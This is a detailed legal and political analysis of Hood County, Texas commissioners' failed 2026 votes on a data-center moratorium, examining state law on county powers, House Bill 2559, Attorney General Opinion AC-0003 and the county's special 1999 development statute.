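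Two of the three opponents, Andrews and Massingill, had argued earlier in the meeting that the county lacked the power to restrict development. Massingill had held a similar view since at least July 2025, when he told the court during the discussion of Project Patriot that the county had little oversight of business. He also had a local reason to worry about litigation. The owner of the bitcoin mine had sued the county for allowing the vote on turning Mitchell Bend into a city, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County residents lose fight to temporarily pause data-center development*.

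Mills had already been warning the court for weeks about the threat of state action. The letter made that threat more credible by showing that a senior senator was ready to press the attorney general to act. It also made the threat public, so members who voted yes could no longer say the risk was only their lawyer's guess.

The second vote, on 24 February, is a useful but imperfect test of how much Bettencourt's letter mattered. By then Slawson had published her reply, and Cook had come to the courthouse to tell the commissioners that they did have the authority. If the letter had worked mainly by making the legislature look united against the county, this support should have weakened its effect, yet all five members voted as they had before. Andrews and Massingill defended their votes by citing Mills, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm. KERA's *Hood County rejects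 second data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Andrews quoted advice that began "The short answer: no." That advice would have given them grounds to vote no even without Bettencourt's letter.

The check is imperfect because the letter still stood on 24 February and a state lawsuit was still possible. The court never voted on the moratorium without that threat, so the identical split does not show how the members would have voted otherwise.

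Van Zandt County's commissioners, by contrast, unanimously approved a moratorium on solar, wind and battery storage projects on 11 February, the day after Bettencourt posted the letter. The lawmakers had asked Paxton to investigate any county that adopted a development moratorium, so Van Zandt County faced the same risk as Hood County. It is unclear whether its commissioners had read the letter, but their vote shows that a commissioners court willing to take the risk could still adopt a moratorium after the letter was public.

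News reports of the February meetings give Jack Wilson's votes but no explanation for them, and he did not respond to the Tribune's requests for an interview. If he was undecided on the evening of 10 February, the letter may have decided the outcome, because his vote alone would have turned a 3–2 defeat into a 3–2 victory. There is no direct evidence that he was undecided, and in October he had put a tax break for a data center on the court's agenda, which suggests that he was more open to the industry than Eagle or Samuelson, although the item was withdrawn before a vote. The moratorium would probably have failed even without the letter, by the same margin and on the advice Mills had already given.

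## The argument that Texas counties cannot pause development

In the letter that the county attorney read out on 10 February, Senator Paul Bettencourt and Representative Jared Patterson made a general argument about Texas counties. Commissioner Kevin Andrews gave a short version of it two weeks later, when he said that the court could not institute a moratorium because the legislature "has not granted such authority," as KERA News (2026) reported. The argument does not depend on anything particular to Hood County or to data centers:

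1. A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute confers on it.
2. Neither the constitution nor any statute confers a power to impose a moratorium on development.
3. A county that adopts a moratorium therefore acts ultra vires, or beyond its powers, and a court can strike the moratorium down.

Texas counties cannot pause development if they have only the powers the state gives them and no statute lets them impose moratoriums. Texas courts have long accepted the first premise. The second is harder to establish because it is a claim about every Texas statute. The lawmakers supported it with House Bill 2559, a 2025 law on city moratoriums, and with earlier guidance from the attorney general's office.

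### The constitution and the Texas Supreme Court on county powers

Under Article V, section 18 of the Texas Constitution, a commissioners court exercises "such powers and jurisdiction over all county business, as is conferred" by the constitution and state law. In *Canales v. Laughlin* (1948), the Texas Supreme Court wrote that the constitution does not give commissioners "general authority over the county business" and that every action they take needs a legal basis in the constitution or a statute.

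The case began when the Jim Wells County commissioners court, facing heavier traffic from new oil and gas fields, voted 3–2 to create an officer who would run road construction, hire and fire the staff and buy the equipment, for $390 a month. Gus Canales, a commissioner who had voted no, sued along with nine taxpayers. The justices agreed that the county could manage its roads as a single system, but held that when a statute prescribes how a county may use a power, the county must use it in that way. The legislature had already provided for similar posts and attached conditions that Jim Wells County had not followed. For example, a road superintendent could earn no more than $1,000 a year, and a county needed its voters' approval before it could appoint a road engineer with such broad powers.

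In *City of San Antonio v. City of Boerne* (2003), the Texas Supreme Court read a much broader grant of power narrowly. Boerne wanted to extend its extraterritorial jurisdiction, the belt of land outside a city's limits over which it has some authority, and needed stretches of county road to connect scattered properties. The commissioners courts of Kendall and Comal Counties petitioned Boerne to include their roads. Boerne argued that the commissioners courts could do this because the legislature had given them "general control" over county roads in 1876. The justices disagreed because the statute listed general control alongside specific powers, such as laying out roads and building bridges. They limited general control to matters of the same kind, meaning those related to public travel.

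Counties have some implied powers. The justices explained in the Boerne case that when the constitution or the legislature gives commissioners a duty, the commissioners also have the power needed to carry it out. In *Canales*, the court discussed an earlier decision that Nueces County's power to build roads implied a power to hire a company to supervise the work. In the Boerne case, by contrast, the court found no implied power to ask a city to include county roads in its territory, because Kendall and Comal Counties could provide safe roads without doing so.

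Bettencourt stated the rule more strictly than the court did, leaving out implied powers. He wrote that commissioners "cannot claim any powers" unless the constitution or a statute expressly confers them, The Texas Tribune reported. Under the court's rule, an opponent of a moratorium has to show both that no statute expressly gives counties the power to impose one and that no county duty makes that power necessary.

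Supporters of a pause can also cite a more generous rule. In 2011 the attorney general's office quoted a court decision that held, relying on the Texas Supreme Court's ruling in *Canales*, that grants of authority to commissioners should be "broadly and liberally construed." The *Canales* opinion also gives commissioners "broad discretion" in using their express powers. These principles help a county only if it has already been granted a relevant power.

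For most counties, the closest thing to a general land use power is section 232.101(a) of the Texas Local Government Code. It lets commissioners adopt rules on subdivisions and plats (maps showing how an owner will divide land) to promote health, safety and "orderly, and healthful development." A county could argue that it needs to stop accepting plats for a few months while it rewrites those rules.

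The argument depends on how strictly a court reads "necessary." A county can write new rules while it processes plats under the old ones, so by the standard of the Boerne case, a pause would probably be useful rather than necessary. The Nueces County decision was looser, since it let the county hire agents who were "reasonably necessary" to build its roads. A court that followed it might allow a short pause. But the pause would cover only plats, and a company that builds a data center on one undivided tract may not need one.

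### What House Bill 2559 requires of cities

Patterson wrote House Bill 2559 and Bettencourt sponsored it in the Senate. The House passed it 127–17 on 29 April 2025, the Senate passed it 26–5 on 19 May, and it took effect on 1 September. The enrolled text, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the imposition by a municipality of a moratorium*, amends a part of the Local Government Code that already regulated city moratoriums. The act refers only to municipalities and never mentions counties.

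Hood County did not have to follow these rules, but a comparison shows how much more a city must do:

| Requirement | A city under House Bill 2559 | Hood County's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | In a newspaper at least 30 days before each hearing, and by certified mail to people who have formally asked for it | The commissioners set the hearing 28 days ahead |
| Hearings | Two, at least 30 days apart | One, on 10 February |
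| Vote | Two readings at least 28 days apart, with three-fourths of all members in favor on the final reading | One vote, with a simple majority |
| Length | 90 days, or up to 180 in total if the council extends it | Up to six months |

If the Hood County vote had gone 3–2 the other way, the moratorium would have passed, but a five-member city council would have needed a fourth vote to reach three-fourths.

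To extend a moratorium past 90 days, a city must hold another hearing and adopt written findings that identify the remaining problem, describe progress on it and summarize the evidence that the city will solve it in the added time. After a moratorium expires, the city must wait two years before adopting another that addresses the same harm, affects the same type of property or covers the same area. Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?* says the bill targets "rolling" moratoriums, which a city renews again and again. The group had recommended that lawmakers vote for the bill.

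House Bill 2559 also repealed the temporary moratorium that had protected cities while they were still deciding. Under the old law, it began on the fifth business day after a city published notice, and the city could stop accepting permits while it held hearings. The required intervals now add up to at least 88 days between the first notice and the final vote, almost as long as a moratorium's initial term. Developers can use that time to file under the existing rules.

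### What the law's silence about counties shows

Bettencourt and Patterson argued that the legislature left counties out of House Bill 2559 "because they lack the legal authority" to impose moratoriums, according to Texas Policy Research.

This argument has some merit. If counties had the power to pause development, a commissioners court could do so by a simple majority after one hearing, while a neighboring city would need two hearings, two readings and a three-fourths vote. A legislature that had just restricted cities this way would be unlikely to let counties do the same thing with so little procedure. The attorney general's office had also advised in 2023 that a county solar moratorium was probably invalid, so lawmakers in 2025 had some reason to think that counties needed no further restriction.

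But a simpler explanation for the bill's silence on counties is that the legislature was amending a law about cities in response to complaints about cities. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes the bill's purpose as changing the law on moratoriums imposed "by a municipality." The authors' later account of why they left counties out is evidence of what they believed, but not necessarily of what the other members who voted for the bill believed. Texas courts look first to the plain meaning of a statute's words, as the justices explained in the Boerne case, and House Bill 2559 does not mention counties.

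A county could argue that because the legislature chose to restrict only city moratoriums, the bill left intact any power counties already had to impose their own. This reading is reasonable, but it helps only a county that can find the power in another statute. Counties have only the powers the state grants them, and leaving them out of a restriction does not grant them a new one.

The rule from *Canales* about prescribed methods doesn't settle whether counties can adopt moratoriums either. The legislature has prescribed a method only for cities, and the rule applies to how a government uses a power it already has, while the dispute is about whether counties have the power at all.

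The lawmakers also wrote, according to the Dallas Observer, that a county moratorium "is not permissible under HB 2559." This is wrong, because the enrolled text regulates only municipalities. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the lawmakers' own statement that the bill left counties out.

House Bill 2559 is therefore weak evidence about county powers. But the argument against a moratorium in an ordinary county does not depend on the bill, because the county would have to identify a statute that authorized the pause even if the bill had never passed.

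### The Franklin County solar moratorium

Franklin County, about two hours' drive east of Dallas, had already tried to pause development without a statute specifically allowing it. In 2022, residents who objected to the loss of trees, grassland and wildlife habitat persuaded the commissioners to adopt a 180-day moratorium on commercial solar development, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms*. The county attorney, Landon Ramsay, warned that the moratorium would be unenforceable, and the commissioners later rescinded it.

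This makes Franklin County an earlier example than Hill County. *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) described Hill County as apparently the first Texas county to pass a moratorium. Hill County may have been the first to pass one on data centers.

On 21 February 2023 Ramsay asked the attorney general's office whether a moratorium with the wording he enclosed would be valid and enforceable. The office answered on 16 August in the Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023). Angela Colmenero, the provisional attorney general, signed it because Ken Paxton was awaiting an impeachment trial in the state senate. Bettencourt and Patterson were almost certainly referring to this opinion when they mentioned earlier guidance.

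The Franklin County text would have barred county officials from accepting, processing, approving or denying any application related to a large solar facility. It would also have barred private companies from building or operating one, or testing whether a site was suitable. Hood County's draft order restricted only what the county itself would accept and process.

Colmenero began with the rule that counties have only the powers expressly granted to them and those necessarily implied from them, citing the Boerne case. She found no statute that specifically authorized a county moratorium on solar facilities. She then considered the two sources of authority that people in Franklin County had proposed, road law and public health law.

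The moratorium document cited several sections of the Transportation Code that let commissioners make rules for building and maintaining county roads, regulate traffic on them and set load limits. Commissioners can also require a bond to cover road damage from certain overweight vehicles. Solar companies have to obey valid road rules like any other road user. But a ban on building a solar farm covers far more than road use, and Colmenero concluded that a court would probably find the part unrelated to roads invalid. The justices had used the same reasoning in the Boerne case, where they limited "general control" over roads to matters of public travel.

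The state's Public Utility Commission similarly argued in a brief to Colmenero's office that Franklin County could not prohibit a solar facility that the commission had certified. But it accepted that even a certified facility must follow traffic rules and weight limits.

### Why a power to enforce health law was not enough

Jerry Cooper, a Franklin County commissioner, argued in his own brief that the county's authority came from section 121.003 of the Health and Safety Code, under which a commissioners court "may enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health." If "enforce" included making new law, the section would authorize almost any local rule with a plausible health purpose, including a pause on data centers.

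Colmenero read "enforce" more narrowly. Texas courts have treated it as meaning to carry out an existing law or compel people to obey it. She also compared section 121.003, the health statute, with section 251.003 of the Transportation Code, which lets commissioners "make and enforce" rules for public roads. The legislature had used both verbs when it wanted counties to do both, but it had used only "enforce" in the health statute. She concluded that a moratorium based on section 121.003 would probably be invalid unless it enforced a specific, existing public health law.

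A county could use the section against a data center that was breaking an existing health law, but not to stop companies from applying to build data centers just because the county suspected the centers might harm people's health.

The comparison of the two statutes is persuasive because both give powers to the commissioners court but differ on the point in dispute. It is a better argument from silence than the lawmakers' argument from House Bill 2559, which does not deal with county powers.

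At the February meeting in Hood County, one commissioner said that the county had a duty to protect public health, including from unchecked data center growth, The Texas Tribune reported. If section 121.003 were the only source of that general duty, the same objection would apply. Even with strong evidence of harm to health, the section would not give the county power to write new law.

### The questions the opinion left open

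News coverage made the opinion sound broader than it was. The Tribune reported in its headline that Texas counties lack the power to ban solar farms, and a 2026 column in The Fayette County Record said the attorney general had determined that state law does not allow counties to adopt solar moratoriums. Colmenero wrote that a court would "likely" find Franklin County's moratorium invalid to the extent it relied on the road provisions or section 121.003. She expressly did not consider whether a county could impose a moratorium "under its other regulatory powers."

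She also declined to address the effects of solar facilities on soil, habitat, wetlands and aquatic environments, which Franklin County had raised. An attorney general's opinion does not resolve questions of fact, so it could not have determined whether a solar farm was harmful enough to justify a pause. Better evidence of harm would not have made the moratorium lawful, because the county lacked the legal authority to impose it.

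In a footnote, Colmenero added that a moratorium usually suspends an existing system of permits or approvals, and that Ramsay had not said which Franklin County system this one would suspend. As examples of county systems, she cited the subdivision rules in Chapter 232 of the Local Government Code and Chapter 231, which she described as "giving some counties zoning authority." Chapter 231 contains Subchapter K, the 1999 law for Hood County.

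The footnote shows that Colmenero's office knew some counties had more authority over land than Franklin County and did not rule on what those counties could do. Representative Shelby Slawson argued similarly in her reply to Bettencourt and Patterson that the guidance they cited concerned a different statutory situation, according to Texas Policy Research. But the footnote does not show that those counties can adopt moratoriums. Colmenero mentioned Chapter 231 only as an example of the kinds of approval a county might have, and she did not analyze any of its subchapters.

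Lawyers disagreed about how much power the opinion left counties to pause development. A commentary on Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms, concluded that the opinion "did not shut the door" on solar moratoriums and that other counties could try to write rules on a firmer legal basis. Gary E. Smith, who represented Franklin County residents in a lawsuit against solar companies, told the Tribune that a properly drafted moratorium could still be enforceable. He also said that an attorney general's opinion "has no legal effect whatsoever," which is too strong, since courts do give these opinions weight.

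Neither Smith's comments in the Tribune nor the Mondaq commentary identified a statute that would let an ordinary county pause development. Better drafting could remove the parts of Franklin County's text that applied directly to private companies, but the county would still lack authority for the rest.

### The position of an ordinary Texas county

A county with no special statute would probably lose a lawsuit over a broad pause on data centers. Its road and subdivision powers cover only roads and the division of land, and it can enforce health law only where a law already exists. The opinion dealt with solar farms, but its reasoning was about the limits of county government, and nothing in it would make a data center easier to stop than a solar farm. The Fayette County Record's columnist expected the attorney general to reach the same conclusion about similar commercial projects, which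 is a sensible prediction for ordinary counties.

Texas courts have not settled whether counties can pause development. In May 2026 Robert Paterson, the land use professor, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that county authority was unclear because the state lacked "a good test case." He still thought Hill County's moratorium was on "good grounds," because it had an end date and the county had said it needed to study risks to public health and safety.

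Those features would help a county show that a pause was reasonable, or that it did not take anyone's property. They help less against the argument that the county had no power to adopt a pause at all. If no statute authorizes a moratorium, a six-month one exceeds the county's powers as much as a permanent one does. Paterson's reasons would matter most if a court were willing to infer a power from the county's existing duties, because a short pause tied to a specific study is easier to describe as necessary.

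Hays County's commissioners backed away from a data center pause in February 2026 because they did not want to provide the test case. Commissioner Walt Smith predicted, "we're going to get sued, and we're going to lose" (The Real Deal, 2026). *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* (Ma, 2026), published in June, covers a ban in San Marcos, the Hays County seat, and cites land experts who said that cities might succeed where counties had struggled because cities can use zoning. House Bill 2559 restricts a city's power to pause development, but a city that can zone data centers out may not need a pause.

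Senate Bill 2038, another law that Bettencourt backed, sometimes lets landowners remove property from a city's jurisdiction, leaving it under the county's usually lighter oversight, according to The Real Deal. The limits on county power therefore affect some land that a city could once have regulated.

An ordinary county could try a much narrower measure. The attorney general's office has accepted that commissioners can require permits for new access points onto county roads, so a county might briefly stop issuing those permits while it studied the damage construction trucks would do. This pause would at least concern public travel, as the Boerne decision requires. It would not stop a project that could use a state highway, and a court might well strike it down if the commissioners' real purpose was to keep out data centers.

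On 24 February, the day of the second Hood County vote, the attorney for Delta County, in northeast Texas, requested an opinion from the attorney general. The Texas Association of Counties lists the request, RQ-0634-KP, as seven questions about whether counties have express authority to impose moratoriums on solar, wind and battery projects or on data centers. A clear answer would cover ordinary counties, whose authority Opinion AC-0003 addressed only by implication. The Fayette County Record reported around the start of June that the request was still unanswered.

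The claim that no statute lets counties pause development needs a separate check for Hood County. Franklin County relied on statewide road and public health laws, while Hood County's draft order relied mainly on Subchapter K. Neither Colmenero's opinion nor the Texas Supreme Court's decisions in *Canales* and the Boerne case had interpreted that subchapter.

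## The 1999 law that gives Hood County special powers

Subchapter K lets the Hood County commissioners regulate eight features of development anywhere in the county's unincorporated area. It does not mention moratoriums or expressly let the county decide what a landowner may use a building for. Both sides of the dispute rely on the subchapter's eleven short sections in the Texas Legislature's *Local Government Code*.

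### How the legislature wrote Subchapter K

In early 1999, Hood County had "no control over development" in its unincorporated areas, according to the Office of House Bill Analysis' *C.S.S.B. 709 76(R) Bill Analysis* (1999). The Senate Research Center's *S.B. 709 76(R) Bill Analysis* (1999) also gives this lack of control as the reason for the law and describes the new power as "limited control."

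The Senate and House disagreed over how much control to give the county. *S.B. No. 709* (Sibley, 1999) listed eight subjects that the county could regulate, and the Senate passed it 30–0 on 19 April. A House committee then cut three of them: the share of a lot that an owner may develop, population density and the size of buildings. These cuts would have left the county some control over roads, sewers and parks but almost none over private buildings.

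The full House passed an amended bill 145–0 on 25 May, and the Senate rejected the amendment two days later. A conference committee of members from both chambers then negotiated a common text. The final version, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to development regulations for certain unincorporated areas*, contains all eight subjects. Both chambers adopted it on 30 May with no votes against. The chambers had probably disagreed about the three powers, because the House committee's other change, a conflict-of-interest rule, is also in the final act.

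### What the county may regulate, and how

The legislature made four findings to justify the law:

- All of Hood County drains into Lake Granbury and the Brazos River.
- People from every part of the state use the area around the lake and river for recreation, or will do so.
- Orderly development of the area and the watershed concerns the whole state.
- Without adequate regulations, development will endanger the area and interfere with recreation there.

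The law's purposes include preventing the pollution of rivers and lakes, encouraging recreation, and promoting "the public health, safety, peace, morals, and general welfare."

The list of powers is more specific. The commissioners may regulate:

1. the percentage of a lot that an owner may occupy or develop
2. population density
3. the size of buildings
4. the location, design, construction and size of streets and roads
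5. the location, design, construction, size and installation of water and wastewater facilities, including connections to a central system
6. the location, design, construction, size and installation of drainage facilities "and other required public facilities"
7. the location, design and construction of parks, playgrounds and recreational areas
8. the abatement of harm from inadequate water or wastewater facilities

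The regulations must follow a county plan for growth and development, and the county must coordinate them with its cities' plans. The commissioners may divide the unincorporated area into districts and set different rules in each. Before they adopt or change a rule, they must hold a public hearing and publish notice of it in a newspaper at least 16 days ahead. Three of the five members must vote for the rule, even if some are absent. The commissioners may also appoint a development commission to advise them.

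Anyone aggrieved by a regulation can ask for a special exception, and the county must have a procedure for such requests. Most other zoning subchapters of Chapter 231 protect farming or telephone buildings, and the one on large new lakes bars counties from regulating public utility facilities. Subchapter K, Hood County's law, does not exempt any industry, so the county can probably apply a rule on building size to a power plant unless another state law prevents it.

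The law's enforcement provisions are weak. A violation is a misdemeanor with a fine of $500 to $1,000 for each day it continues. A developer who broke a rule for a year would owe at most $365,000, a small sum for a company building a data center campus. Cases originally went to district court but now go to justice court, which handles minor offenses. The county may also adopt orders to enforce its rules, but unlike the zoning subchapters for other places, Subchapter K does not expressly let it sue to stop construction. Another Texas law might still give it that authority.

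### Whether Hood County is the only county with such powers

Commissioner Dave Eagle said on 24 February that "we're the only county here in this state with subsection K," Texas Scorecard reported. The subchapter does apply only to Hood County, but the legislature has given other counties special powers over land, and those powers are stronger in one respect.

| Subchapter | Place | Area | Express power over the location and use of buildings |
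|---|---|---|---|
| B | Padre Island, in Cameron and Willacy Counties | Land near beaches, public parks and similar sites | Yes |
| C | Amistad Recreation Area, in Val Verde County | A defined area around the reservoir | Yes |
| E | Very large lakes completed after June 1985 | Within 5,000 feet of the shore, if voters approve | Yes |
| F | Lake Tawakoni and Lake Ray Roberts | Within 5,000 feet of the project boundary, if voters approve | Yes |
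| G | Lake Alan Henry and four other reservoirs | From 5,000 feet to three miles, depending on the reservoir | Yes |
| I | El Paso Mission Trail | A defined historical area | Yes |
| J | Lake Somerville | Within 5,000 feet of the project boundary | No, only studies of the need for zoning |
| K | Hood County | All unincorporated land | No |
| L | Falcon Lake, in Zapata County | Unincorporated land within 25,000 feet of the lake, the Rio Grande or their tributaries | Yes |

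Hood County's Subchapter K is the only one in the table that applies to all of a county's unincorporated land, including ranches far from the lake. But the seven zoning subchapters let counties regulate where buildings go and whether they are used for business, industrial, residential or other purposes. A county with that power could reserve land near a lake for homes and keep data centers off it. Hood County can limit a data center's size and how much of its lot it covers, but Subchapter K's list of powers does not let the county reject a project simply because it is a data center.

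Subchapter K also differs in wording, because it refers only to "development regulations," while the zoning subchapters refer to "zoning regulations" or "zoning and building construction ordinances." Residents were therefore correct to call Hood County's authority unique, but the law is unusual mainly for the amount of land it covers.

### The arguments of Slawson, Cook and Eagle

Representative Shelby Slawson argued the county's case in her letter to Attorney General Ken Paxton on 10 February. She accepted that Senator Bettencourt and Representative Patterson were "technically correct" that commissioners have only the powers state law expressly gives them, Texas Scorecard reported. But she argued that Subchapter K "expressly" gives Hood County regulatory authority, and that the legislature took this "extraordinary step" because the watershed matters to the whole state. She said the attorney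 general's opinion that the two lawmakers had cited was "inapplicable."

Part of Opinion AC-0003 does not affect Hood County. The Texas Attorney General objected that Franklin County could only "enforce" health law. Hood County's commissioners may "regulate," so they can plainly write new rules. The opinion's reasoning about roads is harder for the county to avoid. Opponents can argue that if a power over roads did not support a ban on solar farms, a power over eight subjects does not support a stop on all industrial applications.

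In the passages Texas Scorecard quoted from her letter, Slawson asserts a power to regulate but does not mention a power to pause. Her concession also makes the county's case harder than it needs to be. If every county power must be express, a moratorium fails because Subchapter K does not mention one. But the Texas Supreme Court also recognizes implied powers, and the county would need to rely on them.

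Representative David Cook went further at the 24 February meeting, telling the commissioners that they could adopt a four-month moratorium, write development standards during it and appoint a committee to carry them out. According to Texas Scorecard, his reasons were that the county had "a presumption of validity," meaning that a court would assume the moratorium was lawful unless a challenger proved otherwise, and that "this court has done a four-month moratorium in the past."

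Neither reason settles the matter. A presumption of validity helps more in a dispute over whether a rule is reasonable than in one over whether the county had the power to make it, because a judge can decide the second question by reading the statute. Texas Scorecard gave no date or subject for the earlier moratorium, and no other coverage of the dispute confirms it. If it did happen, it would show that the county once believed it had the power, but not that the belief was correct, unless a court had upheld the moratorium.

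Eagle made the more modest claim that "the law is not decided right now on this issue." He said the statute left a gray area, which he wanted a court to resolve. He was right that the question was undecided. No court had ruled on whether Subchapter K allows a pause, and the attorney general had not answered the county's own request by 11 August, according to Love (2026), in *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign*.

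### The reading of the county's advisers

County Attorney Matthew Mills, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm had all advised that the county had no power to impose a moratorium. According to KERA, Commissioner Kevin Andrews said the outside lawyer had considered what the county could do under Subchapter K. The only reason Andrews gave for the advice was that the legislature had not granted the authority.

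Andrews and County Judge Ron Massingill did not deny that Subchapter K gave the county real power, and they proposed using it to regulate data centers instead of pausing them. Their position depends on the difference between regulating, where a county tells a developer what to build and how and approves a plan that complies, and suspending applications, where it refuses to consider any plan, even one that meets all its rules.

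The three advisers' agreement is some evidence for their view. But Andrews's reason is sufficient only if the law must state the power explicitly. If the power can also be implied, the advisers would have to explain why the power to write regulations does not include a short pause.

### Whether a pause is an implied part of writing regulations

The best argument for an implied power starts with the county's permit system. Subchapter K does not mention development permits, concept plans or site development plans, but the county requires them, and it could hardly enforce a limit on building size without seeing plans before construction. Supporters of a pause can argue that if a power to regulate implies a power to require permits, it also implies a power to hold applications briefly while the county rewrites the rules.

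Vested rights strengthen this argument. If the county took months to write a limit on lot coverage, developers could file applications in the meantime, and the limit might apply to very few of the projects that prompted it.

Opponents can answer that a pause differs from a permit system, in which staff check each project's application against the rules. During a pause, staff check no applications but developers still need permits, so the pause works as a temporary ban on building.

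The county would still have to show that Chapter 231 lets it forbid construction temporarily, despite a general provision that defines the adoption of a regulation to include its "amendment, repeal, or other change." Supporters could describe a pause as one such change, but if the county simply suspended its permit rules, developers could build without permits. The draft order would instead have blocked construction by keeping the permit requirement and stopping the permits.

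Under the test in the Texas Supreme Court's Boerne decision, the county would also have to show that the pause was necessary. That would be difficult because Subchapter K lets the commissioners adopt a rule by three votes after publishing notice, waiting 16 days and holding a hearing. They could have put an interim limit on lot coverage in place in about three weeks.

Supporters can partly reply that the regulations must follow a county plan, and the draft order from the Hood County Commissioners Court called for an updated one. Studying the aquifer and revising a countywide plan takes much longer than publishing a notice. But the county already had a strategic plan and could have adopted interim rules that fit it while consultants worked on a new one, so it is hard to call a six-month pause necessary, though it would have been more convenient.

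A pause lasting only as long as the notice and hearing for a specific proposed rule would have a better chance. It would address the rush of developers to file, and the county could justify its length by the statutory waiting period. Cook's four months would still have been much longer. A court that followed the looser "reasonably necessary" standard from the Nueces County road decision might accept a pause of several weeks, but probably not six months for every kind of large industrial project.

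### Whether the list excludes what it omits

Subchapter K's list of Hood County's powers does not include power over the location and use of buildings. Six other subchapters of Chapter 231 already gave counties that power when the legislature passed Subchapter K, and the legislature added a seventh, for Falcon Lake, in 2007. Texas courts, like others, sometimes infer that when a legislature lists certain things, it means to exclude the rest. The inference is stronger when similar laws include the missing item.

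The wording of the list supports the same conclusion. The word "location" appears in four of the eight items, for roads, water facilities, drainage facilities and parks, but for buildings the list gives only "size." The legislature evidently considered location and chose not to let the county decide where private buildings go.

This is strong evidence against a power to ban data centers permanently, but weaker evidence against a power to pause them temporarily, because none of the other subchapters mentions moratoriums either. If omitting moratoriums from a subchapter were enough to rule them out, even a county with full zoning power near a lake could not adopt one. That may well be the law, but the comparison with other subchapters does not prove it.

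The bill's history suggests that legislators did not mean to let Hood County stop all industrial building for months. Members of the House committee objected to letting the county regulate the size of a building, and a conference committee had to produce the final text. Legislators who disagreed over such a specific power would probably have mentioned a much broader one if they had meant to grant it. The phrase "limited control" supports the same conclusion, although it comes only from staff summaries.

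The law's history also helps the county because the final version kept the three powers that the House committee had removed. So a developer could not easily argue that Subchapter K is only about roads and pipes. The county can set strict limits on lot coverage and building size, and it can make them stricter in some districts than in others.

If the county capped buildings, paving and other hard surfaces at 20% of a site, a new project the size of Comanche Circle could cover only about 420 acres, compared with the 688 in that project's concept plan. A cap low enough to make every data center impractical would be riskier, because a developer could argue that the county was in effect regulating how land is used.

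The phrase "other required public facilities" is the only open-ended part of the list, and supporters could try to apply it to almost any service that a data center needs. But it comes at the end of an item about drainage, so a court that followed the Boerne decision would probably limit it to similar facilities. That reading would cover storm sewers and retention ponds but not a general power to halt development.

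### Whether protecting a watershed covers noise and electricity

The statute best supports rules about water. Runoff, including from a data center's roofs and roads, can reach Lake Granbury from anywhere in the county, which is why the legislature covered all the unincorporated land. The county can regulate drainage, wastewater systems and the size of water facilities. Its power to limit how much groundwater a company pumps is less clear, because the statute's list covers "facilities" and the local groundwater district issues well permits. A rule on the capacity of pipes and storage tanks is easier to defend than a daily limit on pumping.

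Noise is not among the eight powers the law gives the county, although it is relevant to the law's purposes. Constant noise from cooling fans could spoil recreation on the lake, and residents could argue that it disturbs the "peace" that the law is meant to promote. The draft order mentioned light and noise among the factors that could affect recreation. But the purposes only explain why the county has the eight powers and do not give it any others.

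The case for covering the whole county is also weaker for noise than for water, because polluted water can flow many miles downstream, while fan noise fades with distance. A noise rule for sites beside the lake would clearly relate to recreation, but the same rule for a ranch near Tolar would mainly protect the neighbors, and the statute offers less support for that.

The county could reduce noise indirectly by limiting the size of buildings. Its power to require a wide strip of open land around a data center is uncertain, because each of the seven zoning subchapters expressly covers yards and other open spaces and Subchapter K does not. The county would have to defend the requirement as a limit on lot coverage, which controls how much of a site a company can develop but not which part.

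The statute has even less to do with electricity demand, which its findings, purposes and list of powers do not mention. A data center near Granbury that draws hundreds of megawatts affects the state grid whether or not it is in a watershed. The draft order told the Development Commission to make sure that "utilities" were adequate for growth, and the county might defend that instruction under the statute's phrase "other required public facilities." At most, the phrase might cover the location of a substation or a power line, but applying it to the amount of power a private customer buys would be a stretch.

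The county could apply its limits on building size, lot coverage and drainage, and its wastewater rules, to a gas plant beside a data center. Smoke from the plant would be outside the law's list of powers, and the law's purpose of preventing pollution refers only to rivers and lakes.

### Which parts of the draft order had firmer support

Under the narrow reading, the county has only the eight listed powers, so it cannot suspend applications. Under the broad reading, it also has the powers it reasonably needs to write and apply regulations that protect the watershed. Some parts of the draft order would have been legally safe under either reading.

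| Part of the draft order | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring consultants and updating the strategic plan | Firm, since regulations must follow a county plan | Firm |
| New rules on lot coverage, density, building size, roads, water, wastewater and parks | Firm | Firm |
| Study of noise and light | The county could study them but not regulate them directly | Arguable where they affect recreation |
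| Review of whether utilities are adequate | Limited to drainage and similar public facilities | Arguable for public facilities, weak for electricity demand |
| Six-month stop on industrial applications | Invalid | Arguable, but too long and too broad |
| Permanent claim of power to pause "any type of development" | Invalid | Very weak |

The permanent claim is the hardest part to defend because it had no time limit and covered any new kind of development, however little it affected the lake. The six-month stop was more limited, but it still exceeded its legal basis because it applied even to large industrial projects that would not harm the watershed.

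A narrower order would more likely have been lawful under the broad reading. The commissioners could have published specific limits on lot coverage, drainage and wastewater and, until the hearing a few weeks later, delayed only the applications those limits would affect. Under the narrow reading, even that short delay would be unlawful, and the county's safest course would be to adopt the limits as soon as the notice period allowed.

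## The second vote and the request to the attorney general

Commissioners Dave Eagle and Nannette Samuelson put the six-month moratorium back on the agenda for 24 February 2026, two weeks after its defeat. It failed again, 3–2. The day before the vote, County Attorney Matthew Mills had asked the attorney general whether Subchapter K allowed a moratorium. At the meeting, the commissioners also asked Governor Greg Abbott to call a special session of the legislature.

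### Why the pause came back

Eagle revived the proposal after Van Zandt County's commissioners voted unanimously for a moratorium on green-energy projects, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. This gave him an example of a Texas county that had gone ahead, but it was a poor legal precedent. The Van Zandt proposal dealt partly with national security, requiring companies to show that their battery components did not come from countries such as China, Iran and North Korea. Van Zandt County also has no law like Subchapter K that covers all its unincorporated land.

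Opponents of the data centers protested in Granbury's town square on Saturday, 21 February. Alex Wolf, who owns a martial arts school, gathered most of the signatures there for his petition asking Commissioners Kevin Andrews and Jack Wilson to resign. He had more than 200 signatures by the time of the meeting. Wolf had wanted to petition for a recall but said the Texas Constitution does not allow one for county commissioners.

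Residents could now also cite Representative Shelby Slawson's letter in support of the county's authority. But the county's lawyers had not changed their advice, and Mills's request gave members who doubted the county's power a new reason to wait.

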